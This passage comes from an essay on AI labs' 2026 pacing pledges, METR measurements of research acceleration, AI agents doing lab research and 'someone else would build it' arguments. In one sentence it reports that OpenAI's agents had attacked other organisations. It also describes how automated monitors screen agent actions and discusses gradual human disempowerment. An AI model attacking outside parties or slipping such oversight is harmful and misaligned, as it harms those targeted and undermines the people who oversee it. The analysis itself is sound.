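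If the delay takes so little time, it should also do little harm to Anthropic's position in the long race. It could still reduce sales, because customers choose among the models they can buy today, and a model released six weeks late loses six weeks of business.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind,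 and said that the September halt had come "at a real competitive cost".

As Constantin pointed out, the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises as safety improves can still restrain a lab that has not improved its safety. But a limit without a number cannot restrain anybody, and the proposal had none, eleven weeks after four lab heads agreed that they should slow down.

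The two companies have made more progress on how to measure speed. In November, Pachocki suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and that each lab cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Labs could do this without signing a joint agreement. He published OpenAI's figures going back to 2022. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but warned that loss reflects only pretraining, and not the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A lab might therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

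### Did development slow down?

The best public measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. They show development speeding up.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a text. Its perplexity measures how uncertain it is. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI had measured it for 13 of its models, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

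Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

These numbers describe one company and one kind of text, and the steep part of the line is based on less than a year of models. The steepness may also have a cause other than AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the line should flatten once it has worked through the backlog. If AI is driving the change, the line should stay steep or get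 steeper. In both cases OpenAI moved faster in 2026 than in the years before, which is not good news for a slowdown.

Two indices of what models can do, ECI and MCI, show no break to match the faster fall in loss, so models did not necessarily become useful seven times as quickly. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that this gap could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR analysis, warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce a speed limit.

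METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI. They responded by bringing forward their forecasts. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a lab would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the best human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

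Again there is a rival explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still running, noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. On this view, the same change in training sped up each lab once, and Anthropic's speed-up came later. That would explain the doubling without AI researchers and make a further doubling less likely.

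Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the redaction also shows how rivalry hinders outside checks, even at the lab that has opened itself furthest to inspectors.

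None of these measurements can show whether the steps of 30 November worked, because nearly all the evidence comes from before then and the effects of a decision take months to appear. According to the outside estimates that gw cites, the largest training runs take three to four months, so work on the models released in November was probably well under way before Amodei's first essay. METR's figures do show that the heads of the labs were calling for less speed in a year when their own companies were going faster than ever.

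### Why would a lab ask to go slower?

The simplest explanation is that the leaders are frightened and are doing what they can. Anthropic's delay and its transfer of staff support this, since both were sacrifices that no accident had forced the company to make. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was also making other sacrifices, including the transfer. A delayed training run can start in January as though nothing had happened, but a hundred people who spend a year on safety lose a year of work on making models more capable.

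Another commenter suspected "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. A third thought this unlikely because an insider would expose such a public pretence. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit are in a good position to find out, provided the company lets them publish the answer.

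Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have judged that the delay was too short to hurt. Anthropic could also afford a delay more easily because it had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and money raised by selling shares doesn't have to be repaid.

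Publicity could explain some of this. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies. But talk of slowing down is not always good for business, because customers who build products on Claude want it to keep improving. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges had unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from them.

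The labs may instead want to shape laws they expect to come anyway. Lotz reported that calls for restrictions were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift. A suspicious commenter noticed that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office. Some of what Amodei wants would plainly benefit Anthropic. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators are expensive, and an established lab can afford them more easily than a newcomer. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back competitors there.

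Other parts of his proposal fit this explanation badly. Amodei opposes a federal law that would override stronger state laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with every regulation. A company mainly seeking gentle treatment would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points but doubted his whole strategy. Amodei argues that a leading lab can get the others to adopt safer practices, but Mowshowitz replied that staying in the lead also makes them race faster.

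The same person can be frightened of a technology, enjoy the credit for saying so and prefer rules that hurt a rival more. For this test, that mix of motives matters less than what the labs did when slowing down meant giving something up.

### What a lab does alone, and what it asks of everyone

Of the three predictions, the one based on distrust fits the year best. The clearest evidence comes from Amodei, who thinks the law should make every lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build better ones, but has adopted a wait of 14 days for Anthropic. Competition doesn't bind him completely, since Anthropic does wait, but he would not need a law if he could set the pace by himself. The gap between the two waits is a rough measure of how much he believes rivalry limits him, though he calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it.

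OpenAI's halts fit less well, because the company did not make them depend on what anyone else did. They suggest that a lab is freer to stop and repair something than to choose a slower speed. After its agents had attacked other organisations, continuing would also have done the company harm, through lawsuits, angry governments and perhaps further attacks.

By the counterfactual test, Amodei has some power over when Anthropic trains a model, since the run would presumably be under way if he had wanted to start in November. He has much less power over how fast the industry moves. Musk and Hassabis endorsed his first essay, but only OpenAI and Anthropic made the halts and delays in the table, and Hassabis would need the people who run Google to agree to slow down.

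A sceptic could still say that the lab heads have enough power to slow down but only a weak wish to do so. Fourteen days might be as long as Amodei wants to wait when waiting costs money. The events of 2026 don't rule this out, because a weak wish and a strong constraint would both lead to a short delay. The constraint may also have loosened while the wish stayed the same. One of StanislavKrym's commenters guessed that American labs felt safer from Chinese labs by the autumn because they had made it harder for Chinese labs to train models on the output of American systems. If so, part of the restraint came from a longer lead and would disappear if the lead did.

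January will provide some evidence, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic keeps waiting, it will be hard to argue that competition decides everything or that the delay was for show. A lab that wanted a longer wait and was held back only by distrust should also lengthen its 14 days once its competitors adopt a wait that it can verify, and if it doesn't, the sceptic was right.

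## Who directs AI research when AI does much of it?

Amodei wants labs to wait before using a new model in research because AI models already do much of the work of building their successors. This reliance on models weakens the oldest argument for technocracy, that experts will rule because only they understand the machinery. A lab's researchers may soon run projects they know mainly from their models' summaries. Power over the direction of AI could pass from the researchers to their employers, or to nobody if competition leaves those employers no real choice about what to do with the models.

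### What AI does in the labs

AI now does most of the coding and a good part of the experiments in AI research, but it has a much smaller role in choosing what to study, which sets the direction of the research.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

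The company had also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI increases their output, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, in which the company counted one missing answer as a "no", for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

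Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives another reason for doubt. It offers a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a real fourfold productivity gain would have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace by the spring. That looked unlikely at the time, but it looks less unlikely since METR estimated in the autumn that the pace had roughly doubled.

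Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could reach. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

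OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a researcher's, however, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a stricter trial that month, in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were given real tasks from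 Epoch's own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee.

The evidence about choosing what to study is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. For the best model of the previous November, the figure was 51 per cent. This comparison favours the models, since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Picking the next step in an investigation is also a much narrower task than deciding what a lab should investigate.

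OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. This is weaker evidence of human control than it sounds, because the decision to train a larger model takes one sentence to state, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also said that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This is probably true, but any lab would want the public to hear it.

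Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude study how people and AI had done them. A separate copy of Claude then graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. A few months of data, graded by one of Anthropic's own models, are weak support for that forecast.

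### What the researchers can still see

Researchers can supervise only what they have time to look at. In August an automated system checked more than a billion actions by Anthropic's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it means staff know what most agents did only through other software. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

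Researchers could also lose power over the direction of research without agreeing to give it up. If AI agents run 500 small experiments and recommend five for a full-scale trial, the researcher who picks one of the five makes the decision but may never hear about the other 495. Politicians who depend on a few contractors for their proposals already have this problem, and the experts may now face it too.

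### How people could lose control without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole society could drift into this position. Kulveit later criticised Mechanize's essay on inevitability.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't run without people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

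AI that does people's work more cheaply would weaken their influence over companies and governments. Wages would shrink, leaving people with less power as customers. A strike would not stop a firm that could run without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

Competition would then spread the change. A firm whose managers check every AI decision is slower than a rival that checks hardly any, so it has to copy the rival or lose customers. Employers and students would stop investing in skills that AI seemed about to take over, leaving fewer people able to do the work and making AI harder to do without. Companies that grew rich this way could lobby for laws that sped up the process. People might live comfortably for years on shares or state payments while having less and less say over anything. In the worst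 case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues stressed that this could happen without a plot by people or AI systems, and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

The step from revenue to representation is the easiest to compare with history, and the evidence is mixed. Several governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say. Norway, however, was an established democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Democratic institutions can apparently outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them, at least for some decades and in a country where most people still work.

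The result resembles the order in which nobody rules that Winner described, except that firms and governments stop needing most people. Winner's systems still need people as workers and customers, and shape their wants to suit the machinery. In gradual disempowerment, firms and governments have little reason to satisfy even the wants they have shaped. Another difference is that the pressure comes from competition, as in Dafoe's account of how technologies spread, rather than from what the machinery requires. For the past two centuries that competition has probably favoured countries that educated their people and kept them loyal, because such people made a country richer and better at fighting. If AI supplied the wealth and the weapons, ordinary people could no longer count on competition to work in their favour.

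### Could owners or voters stop it?

Owners would still set their companies' goals, however many agents worked there. Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality while Meta's share price collapsed, and automation would not take away his shareholder votes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* similarly describes AI in general as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that owners give the orders and still doubt that a company with rivals could follow money-losing orders for long. Most managers can't hold out for years the way a founder as rich as Zuckerberg can. And if owners did keep full control while everybody else lost their wages, most people would still have been right to worry, because they would have lost their influence to other people.

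People can also take back decisions they have delegated. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models for 11 days in September. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post about letting AI make a society's major decisions, thought that taking decisions back would require keeping human institutions in place, but that this probably wouldn't be enough because the institutions would atrophy. A lab that hired no junior researchers for five years would still have its formal structure, but it might have few people who could take over from its models. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that avoiding deference to AI will become steadily less competitive as models improve, including on strategic decisions. A lab could then still take decisions back, but doing so would put it at a serious disadvantage.

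The theory's weakest point seems to be its assumption that voters and states stay passive. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues by name for this, and expects people to react to powerful AI before it arrives. Some would organise against it, others would organise against those opponents, and many would resist simply because they dislike being pushed. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that anticipating powerful AI might cause. There are precedents for successful resistance, such as British reformers limiting factory hours despite the owners' warnings of ruin. But the owners in 1844 needed their workers, and gradual disempowerment is about what happens when owners don't. Voters would therefore be in a far stronger position if they taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds while governments still needed their work and their taxes, rather than waiting.

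### Leaders who no longer need their staff

Many people expect AI to concentrate power in a few hands. This could happen in AI labs if leaders no longer need the researchers who can now defy them. OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI agents had been able to do most of the staff's work, the board could have let them leave. With such agents, Altman could do the same if the staff opposed him in future.

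A walkout by researchers would be a weaker threat if labs came to prefer AI alone to the best human researchers, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. It might still hurt a company, because one that preferred its AI agents to its people could still do far better with both.

Until then, automation may give some of the staff more bargaining power. Suppose agents do nine-tenths of a lab's work almost instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The lab would work about ten times as fast, and its pace would depend almost entirely on the people who do that last tenth. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The few researchers who choose projects and judge results could halt such a lab by leaving, which would give them more bargaining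 power than any researcher has today. They would lose it if models learned to choose and judge as well as they do.

Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more if AI did most of the research and people only set its direction. A hundred people can agree on a protest more easily than 10,000, but a chief executive can also pick them for loyalty and pay them extremely well. The 100 may also know each other less well than their predecessors did. An Anthropic employee regretted that colleagues now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of each other. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the sessions where teams help researchers with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Veblen thought his technicians were weak partly because they worked as scattered individuals.

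Employees also restrain their leaders because they know what goes on and can tell others. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, Anthropic conceded that the pace might have doubled. Outsiders learned of the difference because Anthropic had let METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a lab had few employees and did not invite inspectors, there might be nobody to reveal that its public and confidential accounts differed.

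### Telling the two forecasts apart

A failed walkout would not show which forecast was right, because ordinary researchers lose power in both. Better evidence would come later, from cases where the head of a largely automated lab wanted something that competition did not reward.

Suppose a new chief executive decides to move half the lab's chips from a profitable coding model to medical research. If the chips move and stay there, the executive has power over the direction of research, and more of it than a leader who first had to win over a thousand researchers. But the lab might return to its old plan within a year, because customers left or because every analysis by its AI agents made the new plan look reckless. If that kept happening at several labs, under very different leaders, it would be hard to say that anyone was directing them.

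| What happens at largely automated labs | If leaders have grown stronger | If nobody is directing |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the researchers threaten to leave | The leader ignores them | The leader ignores them |
| A new head wants different projects | The projects change for good | The old projects soon return |
| Rival labs have heads with different aims | Their research diverges | Their research stays much the same |
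| The head rejects the agents' advice | The decision holds | Competition soon reverses it |

A lab whose founder holds a majority of the votes would provide the best test, because investors could not force a reversal. But if the founder seldom rejected the agents' advice, he might have trained them to recommend what he already wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on code and on the work their agents do. They could also record how often someone overrules an agent's proposal about what to study, and whether the lab still follows the person's decision a year later.

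## Does "someone else would build it" excuse the builders?

If competition would undo any decision the head of a lab made, the head can say that someone else would have built the same AI anyway. People have long defended other trades this way. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped exporting arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

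In frontier AI the argument has to justify much more, because some people who rely on it think their product could kill everyone. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Carlsmith explained why he was about to join the company. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justified the risk of building it. He wrote that the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it instead.

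Anthropic's own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does.
2. If so, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones.
3. So a careful developer is right to take part.

Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls this "a calculated bet". Altman made a similar argument to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

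The conclusion also depends on the premise that taking part doesn't make the coming AI more dangerous. Even if someone was bound to build it eventually, one more competitor could bring it forward by years and leave everyone less time to make it safe.

### A sum that can come out either way

The argument that a careful lab should build because others would anyway depends on how much its entry speeds up the race. Suppose that five labs are equally likely to lead, and that the risk of disaster is 5 per cent if the careful one leads and 10 per cent if any other does. The average risk is then 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the careful lab. But if its entry speeds up the race enough to add 1.5 percentage points to the risk whichever lab leads, the average becomes 10.5 per cent and the argument fails.

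Other effects can reverse the answer again. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| Added assumption | Average risk with the careful lab | Average risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 10% |
| Its entry adds 1.5 points to every lab's risk | 10.5% | 10% |
| Its rivals copy its precautions, which takes 1 point off the risk from each of them | 9.7% | 10% |
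| Its staff would otherwise have worked for those rivals and taken 0.5 points off the risk from each | 9.7% | 9.5% |

The last row reflects a warning from Carlsmith. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but notes that anyone who imagines one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He considers the concentration of safety researchers at the company a real concern.

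How often the careful lab leads also matters. If it led half the time instead of one time in five, the average risk would be 7.5 per cent before any effect on the race. The lab could then add almost 2.5 points to everyone's risk and still do some good. This gives a careful lab a reason to want the lead, though Mowshowitz objects that leading makes rivals hurry.

Whether to start a lab and whether to close it are separate questions. In the second row, starting the careful lab was a mistake. But if the extra 1.5 points are permanent because the rivals have already sped up, closing it would raise the average from 10.5 to 11.5 per cent. The argument can therefore justify staying in a race the lab should never have joined, which is uncomfortable because a company could excuse almost any past recklessness this way.

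### How much does one more lab speed up the race?

Nobody has measured this, and most of the people in a position to estimate it work for the labs.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that research motivated by safety could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, and the company had once taken that danger seriously enough to hold a product back. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as a better alternative to Google, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot less than three months later. This is probably the clearest case of one lab hurrying another.

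Anthropic no longer holds back in this way, and its models are now among the most capable on sale. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed not to push the frontier. He also accepts that its researchers have helped speed up AI. Several of its founders helped bring about the AI that was "coming regardless" by working out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data, and by leading the work on GPT-3, an early large language model.

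In July 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what would happen if the company dropped out. Karnofsky considered a stronger case, in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stays away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", mostly because fewer talented people would be working on AI. He thought the remaining companies would take the investment and be glad to have less competition. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. His answer is an informed guess about leaving a crowded race in 2025. We can't infer from it what would have happened if the founders had stayed out in 2019, when far fewer people were building large models.

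The evidence that rivals copy a careful lab is better. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reported in a review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside institute's analysis, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to them. But a company can publish a framework without becoming safer, and nobody knows how much, if at all, these documents reduced the risk.

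The race has also changed Anthropic's own policy, which originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the sum, dropping the commitment raises the careful lab's own 5 per cent. If that figure rose to 8, the benefit of having the lab in the race would shrink from 1 point to 0.4, before counting any harm from extra speed. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is some evidence against such an increase.

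In the published note *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that the company's 2023 statement discussed neither the incentives of its founders and funders nor how its actions would affect other labs. Part of that gap remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", arguing that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If the danger across the industry is high, Anthropic must then describe its rivals' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. The list doesn't include how much Anthropic's own models make those rivals hurry, although that effect determines how much danger the company adds.

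### When nobody could have stopped it alone

If the sum does favour the careful lab, its builders have a justification, which is stronger than an excuse. People who offer an excuse admit that they acted wrongly but say they could not reasonably have avoided it. Anthropic claims that building AI is the right choice in a bad situation. Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and better co-ordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless.

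Philosophers disagree about how much it matters who does a thing that will happen anyway. Taliaferro (2017) suggested that for utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, it may be an open question who should cause an injury that nobody can prevent. Butterflies and Wheels denies that even a theory that judges acts by their results can justify the "someone else would build it" argument. MacAskill (2014) held that every moral theory should give some weight to whether a person makes a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse a lab merely because the lab has rivals. On this view, the lab would have to compare the world with and without itself, including its effect on how fast everyone else moves.

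In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case much like Anthropic's. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that a utilitarian would tell George to accept, and that this advice ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

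Even someone who thinks George should take the job can doubt that a frontier lab is in his position. George does good by working more slowly than his replacement would. A lab that wants to influence the frontier has to keep up with it, so it can't do good that way for long.

When people assign blame, they do consider whether someone else would have done the same thing. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, proposed that people imagine somebody else in the person's place and ask how likely the outcome was to change. Their model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, and their experiments supported it. People could still be wrong to assign blame this way.

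The excuse would fail in at least one kind of case. Imagine that the risk is 10 per cent whichever of five labs builds the AI, and that any one of them would build it if the others stopped. Each lab can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the danger, even though together they create all of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, all the labs can be to blame even if each one's marginal risk analysis is accurate. Anthropic's policy has some protection against this, since the company promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision in which the marginal argument plays a major role.

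The philosopher Sartorio argued that people can even be responsible for outcomes they did not cause. In one of her examples, a chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button, and neither does. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, yet it would be absurd to blame nobody.

Unlike these workers, labs can talk to each other and often know what the others intend. If a worker knew that his colleague would never press the button, he would have little reason to press his own but a strong reason to phone the colleague. Similarly, a lab that can't slow the race alone may still be to blame if it does little to arrange a joint slowdown.

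Karnofsky accepts this reasoning for problems such as littering, where everyone would be better off if people who thought alike all held back, but he denies that it applies to AI because too many other developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He says that a person who fights off tigers in the wilderness has not betrayed a partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for not asking Anthropic to shut down on its own, saying that some competitors planned to charge ahead whatever anyone else did.

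Both men were speaking in 2025. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. If they meant it, several of the main competitors would rather not race. Karnofsky's description may still fit other companies, but it gives Anthropic less reason to race against OpenAI and Google than it did in 2025.

### Who gains when people call AI inevitable?

The first premise, that powerful AI is coming regardless, is also useful to the companies that state it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff called this sort of claim "inevitabilism". She was writing about companies that gather data from phones, homes and streets, whose leaders described a fully connected world as certain to arrive. Zuboff thought they were presenting a business strategy as a law of progress, and that this discouraged people from objecting.

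*The inevitability fetish* adds that the claim can be self-fulfilling. Investors pay for chips and electricity because they believe that powerful AI is coming, and without their money it would be less likely to come. The claim also discourages opponents. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes Amodei making a similar point about people he disagrees with, whose belief in inevitable doom he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If predicting doom can help to cause it, executives who predict powerful AI can presumably help to bring it about too. Frazier also advises policymakers to treat Amodei's views with some scepticism because of his financial interest.

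Companies are not alone in describing the future as nearly fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos and finds deterministic assumptions in all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could exterminate humanity, expects catastrophe unless governments halt the AI race. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who wants faster development, rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets and more technology as the only way to prosper. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI already does to marginalised people, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain control over research.

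Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only one text per camp, and they say that they did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers. They also stretch the word "deterministic" by applying it to MIRI and DAIR, which make conditional forecasts. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is making the same kind of forecast and is not a fatalist. DAIR also explicitly defends the right to refuse to build a harmful system, which is close to the opposite of saying that AI is coming regardless.

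A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. A roofer who says an old roof will leak wants the work, but may be right. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have an interest too, since they need people to believe a ban could work. But the history of invention supports only the weaker claim that somebody eventually builds most important technologies.

But the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on what investors, engineers and governments expect, whereas the roof will leak whether or not anyone believes the roofer. A single lab that stopped calling AI inevitable would probably change very little, but if all the labs stopped, they might find it harder to raise money, and governments might find it easier to say no to them.

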